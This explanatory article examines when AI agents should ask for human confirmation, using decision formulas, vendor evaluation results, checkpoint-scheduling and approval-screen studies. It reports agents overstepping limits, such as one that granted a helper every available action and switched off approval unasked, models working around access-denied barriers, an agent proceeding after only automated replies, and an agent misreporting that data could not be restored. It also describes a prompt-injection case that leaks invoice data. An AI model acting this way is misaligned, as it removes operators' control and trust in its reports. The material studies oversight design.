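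OpenAI credits confirmations with reducing the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. On 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. A confirmation stops a mistake only if the agent asks and the user notices the mistake, so at that rate a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%.

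A cruder rule sorts requests by technical type. Microsoft 365 Copilot asks the user before it sends data to a plugin, which connects it to an outside service. The user normally gets an "always allow" option for GET requests, which fetch information, but not for the types that create, change or delete it. A program can apply this rule without any judgment. But the rule can be too strict, because some harmless searches use the other types, or too lax, because a GET request can leak private data in the web address it asks for. At launch, OpenAI limited ChatGPT Agent's command line to GET requests for images and certain datasets.

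### Acting, asking or holding back

Fixed tiers don't account for how confident the agent is. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a rule that does. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this. Horvitz's rule uses that probability to compare the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing, and picks the highest.

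Suppose the Lisbon organisers write that the opening session has moved to the evening before. The agent could change the flight, ask the operator, or leave the booking unchanged. The invented figures below show the value of each choice to the operator, in pounds.

| Choice | Operator wants an earlier flight | Operator doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the flight | 100 | −300 |
| Ask | 90 | −10 |
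| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the operator wants the earlier flight, the expected utilities are:

Change: 100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300

Ask: 90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10

Do nothing: 0

The agent should do nothing if p is below 10%, ask if p is between 10% and about 97%, and change the flight if p is higher. Designers of confirmation rules can easily forget the option of doing nothing, but an agent that often suggests changes the user is unlikely to want is a nuisance even if it never acts on them.

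The thresholds depend on the cost of an interruption, which is £10 in the table. If that cost rises to £40 because the operator is busy, the agent should ask only when p is between 40% and 87%. Above £75, asking is not the best choice at any value of p. Horvitz stressed that such costs depend on what the user is doing at the time.

Operator, by contrast, was supposed to ask before every purchase, even when it was confident. This wastes some of the user's attention, but it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with clarifying questions, using such estimates to decide when to ask saved less attention than instructing the model to ask sparingly.

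### When the reviewer can miss the mistake

Horvitz's calculation, as described here, assumes that users answer correctly when asked. Confirmations are less reliable than that, because a user may approve a bad action without noticing what is wrong with it.

Let p now be the chance that a proposed action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of asking, and d the reviewer's catch rate. An agent that acts without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If it asks, the operator pays c for certain, and a share 1 − d of the mistakes still gets through, which makes the expected loss c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net benefit of asking:

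(1 − p)L − [c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L] = (1 − p)dL − c

Asking therefore beats acting when (1 − p)dL > c.

Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time, a mistake would lose £1,000, and each confirmation request costs £2 of the operator's attention. A reviewer who catches every mistake saves £10 in expected loss per request, for a net gain of £8. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes, the rate in an experiment on human approval covered later, saves only £1.36. Asking then costs 64p more than it saves, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of mistakes. With the weaker reviewer, it is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about £1,470 or the agent is right less than about 98.5% of the time.

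When a reviewer can't reduce the expected loss from an agent's actions, something else should reduce it before the agent acts. If one in a hundred of an agent's proposals goes wrong and each failure loses £1,000, the expected loss is £10 per action, with or without the reviewer's approval. A refundable fare that cuts the possible loss from £1,000 to £50 reduces the expected loss by £9.50 without a reviewer, so it is worth paying several pounds extra for.

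The formula leaves out false rejections. If the reviewer blocks a share f of the right actions and each one costs G, for example because the fare has gone by the time the operator thinks again, asking is worthwhile only when

(1 − p)dL > c + pfG

Because p is close to 1, the expected cost of false rejections is nearly fG. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of correct bookings and each lost booking costs £200, false rejections cost £9.90 per request on average, so even a reviewer who catches every mistake is no longer worth asking.

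Other omissions favour asking. An operator who spots a wrong date can correct it instead of just blocking the booking, which recovers some value as well as avoiding a loss. The agent may also overestimate p. If it is right only 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves £6.80, and the confirmation is worthwhile. But c and d depend on how often the agent asks, because approval fatigue lowers the catch rate on the next request, so a rule that treats each request separately will make the agent ask too often.

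### Decisions that belong to the operator

So far we have treated a confirmation as valuable only because the agent might be wrong. Suppose an agent has read years of its operator's correspondence and can predict which job offers the operator would accept, making one error in 10,000 predictions. Getting out of a wrongly accepted job would cost £10,000. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only £1 of expected loss while using £2 worth of attention, so by the formula the agent should accept the job without asking.

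Most people would object to this, even if the odds were better. Whether to take the job is the operator's decision, and an agent that makes it for them has taken it away, however good the choice. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo applied a similar principle to medicine in 1914, when he wrote that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault, whether or not the operation goes well. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a human representative also needs more than a correct guess about what the principal wants. They have actual authority only if their belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to them.

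A defender of expected utility could reply that the calculation left out the harm of taking a decision out of the operator's hands. If K is that harm, the agent should ask when (1 − p)dL + K > c, which gives the right answer about the job. But this rule would still let the agent accept the job without asking if the interruption were disruptive enough, and people who hold the consent view deny that this would justify it.

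The consent view doesn't require a confirmation for every such action, because people can consent in advance. Someone who tells an assistant to accept any speaking invitation in Lisbon has already made the decision. But the permission has to cover the case at hand, and a broad "always allow" clicked months earlier may not. Clicking through without reading doesn't count as real consent on this view, because the reviewer hasn't understood what they approved.

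It applies most naturally when the agent commits the operator to other people or speaks in the operator's name, such as by taking a job, signing a lease or making an apology. When the agent buys printer paper, the operator probably cares only that the right paper arrives, so the formula is a reasonable guide.

### How often agents ask when they should

Confirmation recall has changed little since OpenAI first published it. When OpenAI switched Operator from GPT-4o to o3 in May 2025, it reran the January evaluation and reported 94%, up from 92% (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, it gave lower figures for both versions of Operator alongside those for ChatGPT Agent. The July 2026 rows in the table show OpenAI's general confirmation scores, which may not come from the same test.

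| Published | System | General score | Financial transactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | – |
| May 2025 | Operator (o3) | 94% | 100% |
| July 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 90.8% | – |
| July 2025 | Operator (o3) | 92.1% | – |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 91.0% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 98% |
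| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 100% |

The figures for a single system changed by one or two points between publications, so differences of that size between systems mean little. If accurate, 91% means that about one in eleven actions that needed confirmation went ahead without it. OpenAI thinks the 91% figure understates how often ChatGPT Agent asks, because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test.

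The scores are much better for actions that OpenAI classes as critical. ChatGPT Agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes communications. The later models score 98% or 99% on high-stakes communications. Most of the misses therefore involve actions outside the critical categories, though some of these, such as setting a medication reminder, can still matter a great deal to the user.

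These results also depend on the rules the model receives. OpenAI supplies its confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, and lets outside developers substitute their own. A high score therefore shows that the model follows the policy it was given, and another company's product built on the same model may request confirmation far less often.

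### What the confirmation policy prevents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more direct test. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, and compared the number of bad outcomes with and without the confirmation policy. Every task could be completed safely.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
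| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by four fifths. Astra's rate was already much lower, and the policy made little difference to it except on transactions. It didn't reduce Astra's data exfiltration, the release of private data to people who shouldn't have it. A likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious last step, while an agent can leak data during ordinary work, such as filling in a form or sharing a dashboard, without recognising that the rule applies. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the percentages are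 a poor guide to everyday rates. On a separate internal benchmark of hard business scenarios, OpenAI found that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol, and that confirmations and automated review further improved both models' results.

### Destroying data and going beyond the request

An agent can ask for confirmation before a damaging action only if it foresees the damage. OpenAI tests for this by placing a user's changes in a coding agent's workspace and checking whether the agent finishes its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for leaving the changes alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. On a stricter measure that also requires a correct solution, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts to address this problem, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid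 overwriting changes without those prompts.

To estimate how often models exceed a request in real work, OpenAI replays its employees' past coding sessions. A new model takes over the final turn, another model simulates the tools' responses, and a monitor grades the result for severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI found more level 3 behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. It attributed the increase partly to Sol's greater persistence and its tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. The rate fell with GPT-6 Astra, which had 34 flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

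In one of Astra's flagged sessions, a user asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the fixes when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available action across the connected chat, code and task systems. It also switched off approval for individual actions, which the user had not asked for, and then published and scheduled the helper.

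Models also differ in how they react to obstacles. In another OpenAI test, agents encountered barriers they should have respected, such as access-denied messages. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, but a barrier is still a good time for an agent to ask for confirmation, because it often marks the limit of what the operator has permitted.

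### Asking without waiting for the answer

A high recall score doesn't help the operator if the agent asks for confirmation and then proceeds without the user's approval. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed this behaviour while testing Astra for OpenAI. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it proceeded after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. It is unclear from the summary whether the 27% refers to all runs or only to those where Astra had asked.

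Yue's agent went ahead because it had lost her instruction to wait, whereas Astra, at least in those cases, knew that nobody had answered. AISI built the scenario to tempt the model, and Astra often suspected a simulation, so the rate may not apply to ordinary work. The result still shows that asking and waiting are separate behaviours and need separate tests.

Clearer limits made Astra much less likely to act out of scope. When the exercise didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets or took similar out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

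### Needless requests

Recall measures the share of necessary confirmations that an agent requests, so it doesn't penalize unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its operator would soon stop reading the requests. Judging a confirmation rule therefore also requires knowing how often the agent asks unnecessarily, which OpenAI's tables of confirmation scores don't include.

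Most actions are harmless, so if an agent asked about even a modest share of them, most of the requests the operator sees would be unnecessary. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 actions need confirmation, and that it asks about nine of those and 20% of the other 90. The operator then gets 27 requests, 18 of them unnecessary.

OpenAI tests whether a monitor can tell from an agent's reasoning that it is avoiding work by asking for permission when the task is clear and no policy requires a pause. The test doesn't measure how common this is. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, and that it may stop where the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Researchers including Vijayvargiya and colleagues have counted unnecessary clarifying questions, but asking what the operator meant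 is different from asking them to approve a finished action.

### What Dots and Muse ask before doing

OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra and can work for long periods without a prompt, so OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them. OpenAI says the general purpose of such policies is to get approval before actions such as making purchases or sending certain communications. A dot must also avoid engaging with agents outside its ecosystem unless the user explicitly asks it to. The software that runs dots gives their policy higher priority than Codex gives its own.

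Human testers posing as coworkers and online services found weaknesses in how early dots sought confirmation and handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI revised the policy and reported that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. That suggests the policy can still require confirmation after a user has tried to waive it. If the purpose of confirmation is to obtain consent, this requirement is hard to justify, since the user has already agreed. It makes more sense as protection against error and deception, because a user who says "never ask" hasn't foreseen situations such as receiving an email forged to look like it came from a colleague.

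A long-running agent must also notice when a permission lapses. In 49 test episodes, OpenAI changed the task or its surroundings partway through, for instance by revoking a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. They did worse in a second test, where they had to infer the limits across a series of related tasks because the scope often changed without the user mentioning it. A dot overstepped in 8.6% of samples when five tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten in between. These were moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, and OpenAI found no severe ones.

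ChatGPT's settings for connected apps let the operator choose more directly which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always ask" option, which requires approval both for reading an app's information and for making changes, and an "Allow read actions" option, which requires approval only for changes. OpenAI presents these as app settings, which are separate from a dot's confirmation policy.

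Meta's personal agent, Muse, checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately and asks the user for permission when it judges this necessary. The user can also view a record of what happened. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow an action Muse proposes, block it or refer it to the user.

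Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything there. They can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, which reduces scope creep. Meta's executives told Axios that they were concerned about approval fatigue. To limit it, Muse carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised and asks about the more sensitive ones.

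## Placing confirmations within a long task

If an agent enters the wrong week on its first search form, the forty hotel pages it then loads all show prices for the wrong trip. Loading a page needs no confirmation, so a rule that judges actions one at a time lets the agent continue until it asks to pay. If the operator notices the mistake at that point, they have to wait for a second search; otherwise they lose £846.

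An operator who checked every page would catch the mistake at once but save little time over searching by hand. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, look for the schedule between these extremes that takes the least time. They call each stop a confirmation, though most are checkpoints in the sense used here.

### How people find an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks, such as booking travel, filling a grocery cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent also let them take over at any moment, but six said this left them unsure when to look.

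Most users dealt with mistakes the same way. They first compared the final screen with what they had expected (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they skimmed the history, then went through it from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnosis). They told the agent how to fix that step (correction) and waited while it repeated everything from there (redo). Of the 40 runs, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

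Participants failed to identify an error in five runs. Two were hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as an error. For example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The other three were in Overcooked, a cooking video game. The players saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

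### The expected time of a schedule

The model turns this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has verified every step up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. T[i, j] is the expected time still needed to get the whole task right. V(i) is the smallest value of T[i, j] over all possible choices of j, and V is zero once the user has verified the last step. Then:

T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ F(m) · [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

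The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms are:

- confirm(j) is the time the user takes to judge whether the work up to step j is right.
- P(i, j) is the probability that the agent got every step after i right, up to and including j. In that case, only V(j) remains.
- F(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. The user then inspects the steps from i + 1 to m, explains the mistake, and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j.
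- V(m − 1) is the time remaining after that. The user now knows that everything before step m is right, but step m and those after it could still go wrong again.

The agent's first pass through the steps takes the same time under any schedule, so the formula leaves it out. Correction time does not affect the choice of checkpoints either, because the user has to fix every error no matter when they find it.

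A program can find the best schedule by working backwards. When only one step remains, the agent can stop only after that step, which gives the value of V just before it. When two steps remain, the program uses that value to compare the two possible stops, and it continues this way back to the start. Solving the smallest problems first and reusing the answers is called dynamic programming.

### A task with five steps

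Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task whose steps succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. When only step 5 remains, the user spends one unit confirming it. If the step is wrong, which has a 15% chance, inspecting and redoing it takes two more units, and the user must then confirm it again. The expected time is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), or 1.53 units. Applying the formula to the earlier steps gives the rest of the table.

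| Next step to run | Best next checkpoint | Expected time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 2 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 5 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If all goes well, the user checks after step 2, and the agent then runs steps 3 through 5 without stopping. The second row matters only if the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong.

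The early check is worthwhile because there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first two steps is wrong. Without it, the agent would build three more steps on the mistake and have to redo them, adding an average of 0.51 × 3 = 1.53 units of work. The check also saves 0.34 units of diagnosis, since the user needn't inspect steps 1 and 2 again if a later step fails. It adds only 0.49 units of checking, because if either step is wrong, the user would have to look for the error anyway.

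Another check after step 3 would add 0.90 units by the same reasoning. But step 3 fails only 10% of the time, and only two steps follow it, so the check would save only 0.20 units of redoing and 0.25 of diagnosis. Steps 4 and 5 are slightly less reliable than step 3, but an error there wastes little work because at most one step follows.

Checking after every step would take 8.96 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.68. Moving the first check from step 2 to step 1 raises the total only to 7.69. Having a check somewhere among the weak early steps therefore matters more than its exact position.

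### The test with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues simulated agents that shopped online (8 steps), edited images (12 steps) and played Overcooked (16 steps). They assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step, so about a third of runs would contain no error. Each of the 48 participants supervised each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

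The checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because the user had fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred the single check.

The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. The checkpoints shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made it 4.5% longer when the error came late.

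Six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted error, which favours checking. With an agent that rarely makes mistakes, most checks would take up the user's time without revealing an error. The participants also had no other work for a checkpoint to interrupt, which may partly explain why 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedule with randomly placed checkpoints, simulating 5,000 runs for each frequency. Very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, while very many took too much time to carry out. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than random placement at its best frequency. So when the steps of a task are about equally reliable, a designer can get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

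### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, which was already doubtful for the hotel bookings. It also assumes that one bad step makes everything after it wrong. This is true if the agent searches for the wrong week. But if it misreads the price of one hotel out of forty, the other 39 prices are unaffected, and looking them up again would be pointless.

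Once the user has approved a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct. If the user has missed a mistake, later diagnosis will start from the wrong place. The formula also gives a step the same chance of failing after a correction as before it, although the user has just explained what went wrong. This probably leads to too many checks after a correction.

The model accounts only for time, as if the agent could redo a wrong purchase. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. On the Lisbon trip, the agent should stop before paying even if the schedule has no check there.

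The schedule also depends on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. About 15% of runs would still contain an error at 99% accuracy, but finding it at the end would take less time than checking for it along the way.

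Zhou and colleagues chose accuracies consistent with benchmarks where agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents have improved since, which is a reason for fewer checks, but they also take on longer tasks. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has only a 37% chance of getting all the steps right in a 100-step task, so checking only at the end becomes risky again.

A single average success rate can also hide a run of less reliable steps. When Zhou and colleagues set the success rate at 90% early in a task, 75% for four steps in the middle and 95% afterward, the model placed more of its checks around the middle steps. They recommend estimating these rates from real use and not from benchmarks alone, since an agent may do much better on a benchmark than on a user's tasks. Users' impressions are not a reliable guide either. Many participants thought grocery shopping was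 too trivial to need many checks, although agents often failed at it.

### Calling the operator back

Operators are often doing something else when a checkpoint reaches them. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company. Ten often watched their agents for mistakes, and one of them stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agents' working notes hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work, which often held their attention for longer than they had intended.

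The participants wanted help they could ignore and disliked the idea of pop-ups. Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists choices the agent has made without being told, such as the formula for working out how many dishes a party needs. The user can ask about a choice without interrupting the agent and prepare a correction for its next turn. In a test, 16 people spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Sidecar helped them notice what their instructions had left out, but it increased their mental workload.

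The typical wait in that test was a little over a minute, and Zhou and colleagues' trials lasted about four minutes. An operator who returns to an agent after three hours may have to work out what the task was before judging how it is going. Each confirmation would then take longer, and in Zhou and colleagues' model the best schedule would have fewer of them. But an early mistake wastes more work in a three-hour run. One reasonable compromise is to check a few minutes in, while the operator still remembers the request, and then leave the agent alone for much longer.

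Constant watching is not a realistic alternative to confirmations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study, found that the software developers it studied rarely monitored their agents live. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose sorting an agent's questions by how much a delay would matter. The agent holds questions that can wait until the user returns and signals urgent ones more strongly. In their desktop prototype, Orvlet, a question appears at the edge of the screen without moving the cursor out of the user's document. An operator who runs several agents may want their questions in batches, but Jin, Fu and colleagues warn that batching can delay an urgent decision. *Calm Agent* is a position paper and doesn't measure how much attention the design saves.

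### When nobody answers

When a person doesn't answer a request for confirmation, the safest thing for the agent to do is usually to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a basic pattern for long tasks in which the agent pauses, notifies the person by email or chat, and resumes when they approve. Waiting needn't use much computing power. *The Agent Board* (2026), which describes a shared task board for agents, calculates that a suspended agent needs one model turn to post its question and one to resume, however long the answer takes. An agent that repeatedly checks for a reply uses more turns the longer it waits.

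The agent can also do work that doesn't depend on the answer. While it waits for approval of the £846 package, it could look up trains from Lisbon airport or draft the email to the organisers. It shouldn't send the email yet, because the arrival time depends on which package the operator accepts.

An agent that can't wait indefinitely for a reply needs a rule for what to do when time runs out. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of agents, suspends only the work that needs a reply. If none comes in time, the question stays open, and the system can pass it to the agent's supervisor, which is another agent. It never treats a missing reply as acceptance. The same rule makes sense when the reply must come from a human operator. If the operator doesn't respond to a question about a purchase, for example, the agent might send a reminder, cancel the purchase or ask someone else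 with the authority to decide, but it shouldn't treat silence as approval.

Waiting can still be expensive. Under Horvitz's rule, an agent that cannot get an answer in time must choose between acting and doing nothing. Suppose the package will cost £30 more tomorrow, and the operator would lose the full £846 if it is the wrong one. The agent should buy only if it is more than 96.6% sure the package is right, because at that point the expected saving and the expected loss are both about £29. If the package were refundable for a £50 fee, the threshold would fall to 62.5%.

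However, an operator who requires confirmation for purchases has already said that the agent's confidence isn't enough to justify one. The operator can choose in advance to let silence count as approval, for example by telling the agent to buy the package unless they object by six o'clock.

### Consent and veto in drone supervision

Researchers have compared approval with veto most directly in simulations of drone control. In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. Participants either worked manually, used an aid that needed their consent before it acted, or used one that acted unless they objected. Consent gave the best results overall, as participants destroyed more targets per missile fired, lost less to damage on their drones, and were more aware of the situation than under either alternative. But when the aid was right only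 95% of the time, consent took more work than veto because participants double-checked its proposals.

In a second experiment by Ruff and colleagues in 2004, consent no longer led to significantly better performance, but this was a weak test because participants hardly used the automation in any condition. The researchers had expected veto to help busy operators, but time pressure increased perceived workload under veto and not under consent. Veto gives operators a deadline for objecting, which is one more thing to keep track of.

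Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, gave each operator four drones and compared four levels of automated support. Veto performed best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. An average score can therefore favour veto even when it allows more of the worst mistakes. Operators performed worst with the level that suggested ways to relieve a coming overload and left the decision to them. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to its display, a visual timeline that led people to try to reorganise the whole mission at once, so the result is weak evidence about consent itself.

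People can consent to an action without reviewing it carefully. In a 2001 simulator study by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, airline pilots who were short of time often failed to spot conflicts before they consented, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the drones also lost time waiting for their operators, mostly because the operators had lost track of events and hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* found that including such delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could manage by up to 67%. Even under veto, the reduction was 36%, which would lower a prediction of ten drones to about six.

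These operators were at their screens throughout, which gave them a fair chance to object in time. Someone who leaves an agent to work for an afternoon may not have that chance, so it is better to save veto for actions they can still undo when they return, such as reserving a hotel room with free cancellation.

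## What a confirmation request should show

Suppose an operator asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. A few minutes later a prompt appears: "Allow the agent to send report.csv?" The operator was expecting a report and says yes. But a note from one supplier contained planted instructions that led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file, so the operator has approved sending data they had told the agent not to send.

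Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to show what a bare prompt leaves out. The operator can't see the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the recipient's address, or the file's history, in particular that the agent built it from raw rows. They have to remember the limit they set. The prompt names the action, sending a file, but not its effect, which is that the auditor gets every invoice line.

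Showing the auditor's address wouldn't have helped, because the auditor was an approved recipient. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the proposed action to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited address, is visible in the tool call itself.

### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email, cloud documents or purchasing, and half of the proposed actions broke the stated limits. One screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It put the original limit at the top and the file's history beside the pending action, and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

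| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original limit and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

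The catch rate was 45% with the barest screen and 76% with the ledger, while the false-block rate rose from 8% to 14%. Decisions took twice as long with the ledger, and participants' workload ratings rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale.

Whether the ledger's higher catch rate justifies its extra false blocks depends on how often the agent is wrong. If one proposal in a hundred would lose £1,000, the higher catch rate saves £3.08 per request on average. The extra false blocks cancel that saving if each one costs about £53, before counting the operator's time. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the ledger had far more mistakes to reveal than it would in ordinary use.

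Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. Comparing the log with the ledger isolates the effect of arranging those facts, which is uncertain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the change at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, made no difference, or led to slightly more of them. With only 20 people per screen, a few careless or unusually careful participants could have changed the result considerably. The saving of about five seconds per decision is slightly more certain, since its interval just excludes zero.

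The ledger did not help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. The ledger looked more useful in 12-step tasks as a whole, where participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with it and 20 of 60 with the log. These groups are small and overlap.

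### Recorded events and the agent's own account

Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four design principles. The screen should repeat the operator's limit word for word, because a paraphrase can lose part of it. It should show the actual tool, file and recipient, and the system should check again if any of them changes after the review. It should combine the pending action and the relevant history into one statement of the effect. Finally, it should link every claim to the events behind it and show where evidence is missing, because a summary that the operator can't check may lead them to stop checking.

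All four depend on where the text comes from. An agent that has followed planted instructions might describe its attachment as "summary totals", since those instructions can also influence its description. An agent can also be wrong without an attacker, as Replit's was when it told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data. The ledger therefore takes its facts from a separate recorder, which captures the agent's actual calls and their effects.

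A second component tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the tracker gives the file all of their ancestors:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources recorded for an output z, such as an email. The tracker doesn't need to identify which input the agent copied, so it can't silently drop a sensitive one. But L(z) can include too much. If the agent reads the operator's calendar and then emails the organisers of an event in Lisbon, L(z) includes the whole calendar, even if the email mentions only an arrival time.

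The participants judged statements assumed to be correct, so Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitor that produces them. It compares the recorded history and the pending action with the operator's limits, and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". Of 120 scripted violations, it detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless cases. Without the links between files, it detected 60% of the cumulative violations, down from 86%. Without the operator's limits, it detected 37.5%, which suggests that general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for those limits.

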